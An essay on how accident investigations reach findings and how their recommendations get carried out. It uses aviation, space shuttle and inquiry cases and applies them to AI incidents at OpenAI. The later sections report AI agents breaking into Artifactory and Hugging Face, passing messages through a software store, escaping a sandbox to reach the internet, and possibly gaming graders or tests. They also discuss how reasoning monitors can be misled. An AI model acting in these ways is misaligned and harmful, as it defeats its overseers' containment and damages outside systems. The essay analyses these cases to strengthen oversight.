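The investigators tested the valve that directs hydraulic pressure to the rudder. It had two slides, one inside the other. They found that if the outer slide jammed, the inner one could travel too far and move the rudder opposite to the pilots' command. In March 1999 the NTSB named this as the most likely cause of all three events, and in March 2001 it amended its report on United 585. By then Boeing had fitted redesigned valves to all 737s operating in the United States, according to the NTSB's announcement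 of the amendment.

The revised finding is still an inference. The NTSB concluded that such a jam could occur without leaving obvious marks on the valve, so the lack of marks was not evidence against a jam. The case for a jam relies on the tests and three similar events. The amended report marks new or revised text with a line in the margin, so readers can see what the board changed.

The 1992 finding left the rudder open as a possible cause, but it did not make the aircraft safe. Late that year, the NTSB asked for changes to the valve after a ground check on another 737 revealed a different way the valve could reverse the rudder. In early 1994 the regulator gave airlines five years to make the changes, and USAir 427 crashed that September.

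### SilkAir 185: no cause, or a deliberate act?

On 19 December 1997, SilkAir flight 185, a 737 less than a year old, dived from 35,000 feet into the Musi River in Indonesia, killing all 104 people aboard. The cockpit voice recorder had stopped about seven minutes before the dive, and the flight data recorder had stopped about one minute before it.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in December 2000 that it had found "no evidence to explain the cause of the accident" (*Aircraft Accident Report, SilkAir Flight MI 185*). The US NTSB, which had taken part in the investigation, disagreed. It argued that no mechanical failure had contributed to the crash and that intentional action by a pilot, more likely the captain, could explain it.

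| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate action | The tail was set to the limit of its electrical nose-down adjustment; no single control failure matched the radar track in simulations; nobody made a distress call | Singapore's police found no evidence of a suicidal motive; no recorder covered the dive |
| Mechanical failure | Salvage crews recovered only about 73% of the wreckage by weight, much of it in small pieces | Investigators found no earlier fault in the parts they recovered |
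| An emergency descent that went wrong | An expert for SilkAir thought the start of the dive looked like one | The wreckage showed no sign of fire or sudden loss of cabin pressure |

The agencies disagreed most sharply about why the two recorders had stopped. The NTSB thought it extremely improbable that separate wires had broken several minutes apart and affected only the recorders. It concluded that someone had probably cut the recorders' power by hand, and pointed out that the captain had once pulled the voice recorder's circuit breaker before another flight. The Indonesian investigators agreed that this was possible but saw no evidence that it had happened.

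They seem to have required proof before calling anything evidence. The position of the tail and the order in which the recorders stopped are evidence of deliberate action, even if they don't prove it. The investigators could have left the finding open while saying that deliberate action was the most likely explanation and explaining why they could not establish it. The NTSB went too far in ruling out mechanical failure when more than a quarter of the wreckage was missing.

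The radar data are another reason for caution. In the Singapore High Court case *Clarke Beryl Claire and Another v SilkAir (Singapore) Pte Ltd* (2001), Denis Howe, a retired professor of aircraft design testifying for the airline, calculated that the aircraft would have had to fly faster than sound to follow the corrected radar track. He also argued that simulators are unreliable above the aircraft's tested speeds. These points weaken the simulations, but they don't explain the position of the tail or why the recorders stopped recording.

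Howe defended the open finding by citing United 585, where he believed the NTSB had been inclined to blame the wind and would have been wrong. That is a good argument against naming a cause too early, but not against ranking the possible causes.

The Singapore court held that the families suing SilkAir had not proved that a pilot crashed the aircraft on purpose. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury blamed the rudder valve and ordered its manufacturer to pay about $44 million to the families of three victims, although the Indonesian investigation had found no sign of an earlier fault in the rudder's control unit. The Indonesian report prints the NTSB's objections with a reply to each, which makes it easy to compare the agencies' arguments. Ethiopia's investigators did not do this in their report on flight 302.

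### Mull of Kintyre: when likely is not enough

On 2 June 1994 a Royal Air Force Chinook helicopter flew into high ground on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. It had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder. The original RAF inquiry and civilian accident investigators could not determine the cause, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *‘Gross negligence’ in crash overturned* recounts. Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry nevertheless found both pilots negligent "to a gross degree".

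RAF regulations allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever", according to *The Mull of Kintyre Review*, an independent review led by the retired judge Lord Philip. Lord Jacobs asked how anyone could reconcile that rule with a cause that the inquiry had called only "most probable" (Hansard, 2000). An officer who was 90% sure the pilots were negligent would have been more than certain enough for an ATSB finding about a contributing factor, but not certain enough to blame the pilots under this rule.

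Lord Philip reported in July 2011 that the officers had not met the standard. On 13 July the defence secretary, Liam Fox, told the House of Commons that the findings would be set aside and apologised to the pilots' families (Parallel Parliament, *Mull of Kintyre Review*, 2011). Setting the findings aside did not show that the pilots had flown correctly, and the cause of the crash remains unknown.

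Where evidence was missing, the officers had presumed that people who could not answer were at fault. An AI company could do the same by attributing an incident to an engineer's configuration error because the logs that might show another cause are missing. It is safer to report the error and the missing logs separately, and leave blame to a body with its own standard of proof. The RAF stopped letting its boards of inquiry attribute blame or negligence in 1997.

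### Acting before the cause is known

A decision-maker can act with less certainty than a finding requires. The choice of measures depends on how likely each cause is, which causes each measure would address, and the consequences of being wrong.

The case and all its numbers are invented. After a clinic's AI agent leaks patient files, investigators estimate a 50% probability that the prompt caused the leak, 30% that a recent model update did, and 20% that a faulty mail filter did. If nobody fixes the true cause, there is a 40% chance of another leak within three months, which would cost $2 million. Having a person approve every outgoing attachment would stop 95% of leaks, whatever the cause.

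| Measure | Cost for three months | Chance that it misses the true cause | Chance of another leak | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt | $20,000 | 50% | 20% | $420,000 |
| Rewrite the prompt and restore the old model | $120,000 | 20% | 8% | $280,000 |
| Approve every attachment by hand | $150,000 | 0% | 2% | $190,000 |

The expected loss is the chance of another leak multiplied by $2 million. Rewriting the prompt addresses the most likely cause and has the lowest upfront cost, but it is the most expensive choice once the board includes the expected loss. Rewriting the prompt alone would be the better choice only if the clinic were more than about 79% sure that the prompt was to blame.

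Approval by hand guards against all three causes without removing any of them, and it would probably also catch leaks from a cause that nobody has listed. But over a year it would cost $600,000, or about $755,000 with the expected loss, compared with about $470,000 for the two repairs. These estimates count only the first leak. The clinic should use approval by hand for a few months while investigators run the tests that could distinguish between the causes.

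The answer also depends on how much another leak would cost. If the cost would be less than about $720,000, rewriting the prompt would be the cheapest choice for the first three months. The calculation assumes that each repair fully removes its cause and that the leak had only one cause, so the board should try other numbers before relying on it.

### Interim measures for an AI system

Quarantining a model means restricting access to its weights and stopping every running copy, while keeping it available for tests. This is a sensible first step when investigators suspect one model, but it helps less when the cause may lie in training data or an environment that other models share. In July, a different unreleased model broke into the same OpenAI systems that earlier agents had compromised. Pausing training or testing covers more possible causes but also stops more useful work.

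OpenAI used pauses of several kinds in 2026.

| Announced | What prompted it | What stopped | Repairs or conditions for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Failures that evaluations had missed in a model built for long tasks | Internal access to the model | New evaluations and safeguards |
| August | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability | Many tool-using research runs; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Stronger security for each workload; "more evidence of alignment" for the largest run |
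| September | An agent reached the live internet from a training run | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Confirmation that the gap was closed, plus further attack tests |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that in the July case, the company paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. OpenAI reports that these caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that it judged the ones they missed to be low severity. A replay can test safeguards against known failures even when the cause is unresolved, but it can't show how they would handle a new kind of failure.

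Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided workload by workload what could resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which answers part of the objection that a pause halts research into the problem. But "more evidence of alignment" is a weak restart condition. It doesn't specify which tests the model must pass or how well, so the company could declare the condition met whenever the delay became too expensive.

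OpenAI's monitoring system should also now raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes of the alert that it is a false alarm. Under the old arrangements, staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June, and took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs on 19 July.

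The new monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and that reasoning can be misleading. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The September pause had a clearer condition for restarting. On 20 September, an agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safety case had assumed the model could not get online. The company stopped that run, then widened the pause until it had confirmed the repair and run its own attacks on the system again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet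 blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026).

An engineer can check whether a gap is closed, but closing it doesn't explain why the agent looked for one. Restarting without that explanation is reasonable only if the containment would hold whatever the agent's reason was. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it will no longer allow frontier models to use the internet during training. But the September agent was already supposed to be offline, so the new rule will protect outsiders only if the network controls enforce it.

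Before seeing any results, the company should write down a restart condition that specifies the test, the passing result and the person who decides. Work should resume in stages, starting with the runs that could do the least harm. Someone who is not responsible for the release date, ideally an outside evaluator, should have to agree to the decision.

### How much evidence should a costly measure need?

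Waiting for certainty before acting means deciding to keep the system running. After the Lion Air crash of October 2018, analysts at the US aviation regulator estimated that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a software fix. The regulator let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on one, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March. AI developers have even less time, because they can start thousands of copies of a suspect model in a day.

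Acting on weak evidence can also do harm. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Investigators later linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness in several hundred people. A long pause at one AI company could delay useful products and safety research, and give a less careful competitor an advantage. OpenAI reports great cost and delays from its new security requirements, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

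A pause can be worth making even if the disaster it would prevent is unlikely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a two-week pause costs $50 million and would prevent a $5 billion disaster. The pause is worth making if the chance of that disaster is above 1%. But anyone can justify almost any pause this way by assuming a large enough disaster, so whoever proposes one should have to describe how the harm would happen and why the pause would prevent it.

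Acting early is most justified when the measure is easy to reverse and the harm is not. A company can restart a training run from a checkpoint, but it can't recall credentials that an agent has published. Weak evidence can therefore justify stopping one run for a day. Pausing every large run for months should require stronger evidence or a much greater possible harm, and the company should set a date to review the decision.

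Frequent false alarms would undermine the rule. If most alerts needlessly stop valuable work, staff will be tempted to dismiss the next one within its 30 minutes. OpenAI should record every alert its staff dismiss and have someone outside the research team re-examine a random sample.

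## Making sure the findings change practice

A pause or a quarantine gives people time to act, but findings prevent another incident only if someone makes the repairs and keeps them in place. Organisations often fail to do this even when investigators agree, and disagreement also lets whoever has to make the changes choose between explanations.

### How conflicting reports weaken learning

Suppose one report on the clinic's leak blames a line in the prompt, and another blames the agent's access to every patient's file. Deleting the line takes a minute, while restricting access means rebuilding part of the software. The vendor can delete the line, cite a competent report in support, and call the other finding disputed.

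An organisation can also accept every finding but treat the incident as a special case. The sociologist John Downer described this in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014). Formal risk assessments had put the chance of a meltdown very low, and Downer identified four arguments that protected confidence in such assessments after the disaster. Each could also be made about an AI incident.

| Argument | After Fukushima | After an AI incident |
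|---|---|---|
| The assessment did not really fail | The tsunami exceeded what the plant was designed to withstand | The company had switched off safeguards for the test |
| The failure isn't relevant elsewhere | Other countries have different reactors and regulators | It was a research model, not a product |
| People broke the rules | TEPCO and its regulators neglected their duties | An engineer misconfigured the network |
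| The problem is now fixed | Assessors have learned from the accident | The company has rebuilt the system |

Each argument may be partly true, which makes it persuasive. But people can use them together to explain away almost any accident, and several inquiries give them more material than one would. For example, in the English version of NAIIC's report, its chairman called Fukushima a disaster "made in Japan". A foreign regulator could read this as a reason to change nothing.

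In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI correctly points out that the test conditions did not reflect its production environments and that the main model was a prototype it never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, also took part in the attack, and Anthropic's models have broken into real systems too. OpenAI writes that the lessons apply to the whole industry, so it did not use these points to dismiss the incident.

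People can also learn more from several accounts than from one. If TEPCO's June 2012 report had been the only one on Fukushima, the obvious remedy would have been better protection against tsunamis. The other inquiries drew attention to the regulators' closeness to the industry, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator that September. Downer studied how people explained the accident, not how many repairs followed, so we can't tell from his argument whether multiple accounts do more harm than good.

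Investigators can limit the harm done by arguments that an incident was a special case by turning each argument into a prediction. For example, if the behaviour was peculiar to one research model, other models should not show it under the same conditions. The company should have to test that prediction before relying on the argument.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because rubber seals had failed in the cold. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch and damaged the heat shield.

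The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two disasters in its 2003 report.

| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier signs | Gas had damaged seals on previous flights | Foam had come off on more than 80% of flights with usable images |
| Managers' view | An acceptable risk, since the flights had returned safely | Mainly a maintenance problem |
| Engineers' concerns | Engineers at the booster's maker advised against launching in the cold | Engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them |
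| Who had to prove what | Engineers had to show that launching was unsafe | Engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous |

After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended redesigning the booster joint that had failed and creating a safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA redesigned the joint, which never caused another accident. It also created the office, but the Columbia board found that the office lacked the intended authority and that much of the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for funding. The board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger disaster.

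The board may have found some parallels because it was looking for them. Diane Vaughan, who had written an influential book on Challenger, worked on the comparison. But the safety office's limited authority and funding were on record, and anyone could have checked them before 2003.

An auditor with a checklist could have marked both recommendations as complete. Engineers can test a joint by firing a booster, but the existence of an office doesn't show that its staff can stop a launch. An AI company could test for similar authority by staging an alert during a valuable training run and seeing whether the engineer on call can stop the run without a manager's approval.

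### The record on follow-up

The American transport secretary must reply in writing to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days. NTSB staff assess the reply and board members approve a classification, which the public can look up in a database. A reply can be classified as unacceptable because the recipient rejected the recommendation, offered an inadequate alternative or took too long (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*).

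According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board closed 125 recommendations that year, 113 of them (90%) as acceptable. The 90% figure makes follow-up look better than it is because it leaves out recommendations that are still open.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Open with an unacceptable reply at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60 |
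| NHTSA, the road safety regulator | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| All federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The last column is a backlog from many years, so these figures don't give a success rate. The NTSB is also judging replies to its own advice, and an agency may have good reasons to refuse it. But the system makes refusals visible. For example, the NTSB asked the FAA to bring all commercial air tours under one set of standards. The FAA answered that a new rule on safety management had dealt with the problem. The NTSB disagreed but closed the recommendation because the FAA would do no more.

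Britain has had a weaker system. Ireton's *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations* (2025) explains that the Inquiries Act does not oblige the government to reply to an inquiry or explain why it rejects a recommendation. The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* points out that the inquiry can't press for an answer because it ceases to exist once it reports.

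In 2014, a Lords committee made 33 recommendations on how to improve inquiries, and the government accepted 19. Ten years later, a new committee could identify only one that the government had implemented, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations*. This is only one set of recommendations, and it concerned how inquiries are run rather than public safety. Poor records may also have hidden some progress, though keeping poor records would itself be a failure of follow-up.

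Britain has since made replies easier to track. The UK government's *Public Inquiries* page lists recommendations made since 2024, along with the government's replies and progress. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* page describes how the inquiry sends increasingly firm letters to institutions that fail to respond, and publishes the later ones. These measures let the public see who hasn't replied, but a government that reports its own progress can still say a fix is complete when it doesn't work.

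Ireton also advises inquiries to make fewer recommendations and to name a recipient for each. The inquiry into deaths and poor care at Mid Staffordshire hospitals made 290, while one into child abuse in Jersey made eight. The advice rests on practitioners' experience rather than a controlled comparison. It is especially relevant when several inquiries report on one incident, because overlapping or contradictory recommendations make it harder to know what to do first.

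### The Washington midair collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from airliners, and for failing to act on warning data. The FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on collision avoidance also contributed to the collision, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

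In March 2025 the NTSB made urgent recommendations about the airport's airspace, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB's final report in January 2026 made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The main dispute has been over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. Most aircraft near busy airports have to broadcast their position but don't have to receive other aircraft's broadcasts. In a simulation by the NTSB (2026), ADS-B In first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

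Congress could not agree on how much to enact. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, but the bill fell one vote short in the House under a fast-track procedure. In February the NTSB refused to support the ALERT Act, a rival House proposal, because as introduced it addressed only a few of the recommendations. In April the House voted 396 to 10 for a broad reform bill, but by late July Congress had still not agreed on a final version. Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, insisted that all 50 recommendations were necessary.

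Meanwhile the FAA told The Air Current, a trade publication, that it had fully addressed seven recommendations and expected to address more than half by the end of 2027. In September the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable. The FAA had issued a directive to keep helicopters and planes apart and had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, but had not committed to requiring ADS-B In. Its administrator had told Reuters that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

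On 7 December 2026 leaders of the relevant committees announced a compromise. It was not yet law, but they expected to include it in a year-end package, with a vote likely that week, according to the Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The bill would require ADS-B In on military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, with an exception for special high-security missions. The deadline is 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026), about six years after the collision.

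The compromise also includes outside checks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) lists audits by the transport department's inspector general and a report by Congress's auditors. The report would compare how often agencies used an exemption from broadcasting their aircraft's positions before and after the reform.

The number of recommendations enacted is a poor way to judge the deal. One recommendation that keeps helicopters away from landing aircraft may prevent more deaths than ten about training or paperwork. Lawmakers should ask which conditions behind the collision would still exist once the bill took effect, and what would protect passengers until 2031.

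The case also shows that a single authoritative report doesn't guarantee action. The NTSB got a quick response when it asked one official for an urgent change soon after the crash. But it took almost two years to reach a compromise on a costly equipment rule that affected airlines, private pilots and the armed forces.

### A procedure for following up

The inquiries should combine their recommendations into one list, merge duplicates and mark contradictions. Each recommendation then needs the following:

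| Requirement | What it involves | Example for the clinic's email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named post with the authority and budget to act | The vendor's head of engineering must restrict access to files |
| Deadline | A date, and a consequence for missing it | The agent stays off until the vendor has restricted access |
| Public reply | Accept, accept in part or refuse, with reasons | The vendor replies within 30 days |
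| Test | A result that would show that the repair had failed | The agent opens any file unrelated to its task |
| Later audit | Someone who neither made nor approved the repair checks it | The privacy regulator repeats the test after six months |

A repair that looks sensible can still fail. In February 2025 a train caught fire near Philadelphia, and the NTSB's preliminary findings pointed to an electrical defect. The same fleet had four more fires, two of them after the operator's first attempts to reduce the risk.

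OpenAI had a similar experience before the Hugging Face attack. After agents took over Artifactory, staff blocked the vulnerable routes, restricted the requests agents could make and removed a shared credential from new research workloads. The day after OpenAI restarted the cyber evaluations, agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same product. Blocking the known routes was necessary, but a useful test would have checked whether a determined agent could get out by any route.

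A later audit can show whether fixes have weakened as staff leave, budgets shrink, and people add exceptions to make urgent work easier. The auditor should look for these exceptions and repeat the original test, not just check that the policy still exists.

Measures that several inquiries support for different reasons should usually come first, because they help no matter which account is right. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, letting agents report that a task is impossible would make sense whether they were seeking solutions or information about the scorer.

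A measure may have wide support only because it is cheap or vague. A recommendation from a single inquiry may address a cause that the others had no power to examine, so it should stay on the list and get a reasoned reply, even if it isn't the first priority.

### Applying this to OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's August plan of action covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Some measures were already in place, such as the extension of monitoring of models' written reasoning to reinforcement learning and evaluations for its frontier models. Others were unfinished, including rules on when to escalate misaligned behaviour and tools to stop evaluations across the company. OpenAI has since made progress on the stopping tools. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

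The August plan has no completion dates and does not list a job title responsible for any of its measures. An internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed the work. The committee is further from the research teams than the safety group is, but neither is an outside auditor.

The plan sets time limits for OpenAI's response to alerts but no deadline for telling the public, and it provides for notifying affected parties only "where appropriate". In July, OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. A fixed deadline would make such prompt disclosure depend less on who is in charge or how embarrassing the next incident is.

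OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, and it is OpenAI's best evidence that the plan would work, but OpenAI tested the system against an incident it already understood. Anthropic found that its new monitors would have missed its most serious incident. Detection was only part of the problem at OpenAI, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. A surprise drill would test both the monitors and the staff who respond to their alerts.

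The September escape happened less than four weeks after OpenAI published the plan, which is evidence that the danger remained. For some high-risk work, the plan relied on the same kind of restriction, a stored copy of the web. But OpenAI responded more firmly than it had in June, so its response seems to have improved more than its containment.

### Sharing near misses between rivals

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no effective system for warning other airlines.

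The crash helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots had reason to trust NASA because it could not punish them. NASA removes identifying details from reports and circulates the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid an FAA penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

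AI companies already have a way to report software flaws. OpenAI reported an Artifactory flaw to the product's maker on 6 July, the day after responders found the takeover. But agents had also learned to use a software store to exchange messages and escape, and other developers won't learn from a patch to look for that behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an information-sharing agreement in 2025. The agreement is voluntary, and outsiders can't easily see whether companies share their most embarrassing failures.

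A useful warning would describe what the agents did and under what conditions, the safeguard that failed, and a test that other companies can run. It could leave out training methods and unpatched flaws. A neutral body should distribute it and keep discussions away from prices and product plans, because discussing those could create problems under competition law. Removing the company's name would help less than in aviation, because so few companies train the most capable models that rivals could often guess the source.

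GovAI recommends pilot schemes for a safe harbour, which would give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Without that protection, a company may reasonably fear that its report will be used as evidence against it. But if the protection is too generous, a careless company could escape punishment by filing a report.

The protection should therefore cover prompt and complete reports of unintentional failures and end if the company hides evidence or ignores an agreed repair. It should not prevent victims from suing. A single agency can limit only its own penalties. California, for example, could not stop the FTC or a European regulator from acting on the same facts.

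Public incident databases can help find patterns across companies, but they depend heavily on press coverage and voluntary submissions. Sidhu and colleagues found that the main databases use different definitions and that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so a database that accepts only automated alerts would miss many failures.

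There is also no agreed way to count repeats. If one faulty model update causes leaks at 500 clinics, a database could record one incident or 500. It should record both the common cause and the number of events. Engineers need the cause to judge whether a repair worked, and regulators need the number to judge the harm. A rising total may only mean that companies have started to report more honestly.

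### When a new model arrives before the report

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra eight days after the two August reports appeared. A company can often answer a recommendation about one model by pointing out that it now uses another. But the new model may behave the same way if it was trained on similar tasks with similar graders.

Investigators should aim most recommendations at things that outlast a model, such as the training tasks, the graders, the network and the authority to stop a run. They should also publish urgent recommendations before the final report, as the NTSB did within about two months of the Washington collision.

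Developers should turn each serious incident into a permanent test for later models. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test for out-of-scope attacks, which it could run on every new frontier model and publish the attack rates. An outside evaluator should keep some versions of the test private, because a model trained on the known version may have learned only to pass it. The evaluator should run the private versions before each major release, since an annual audit could miss several generations of models.
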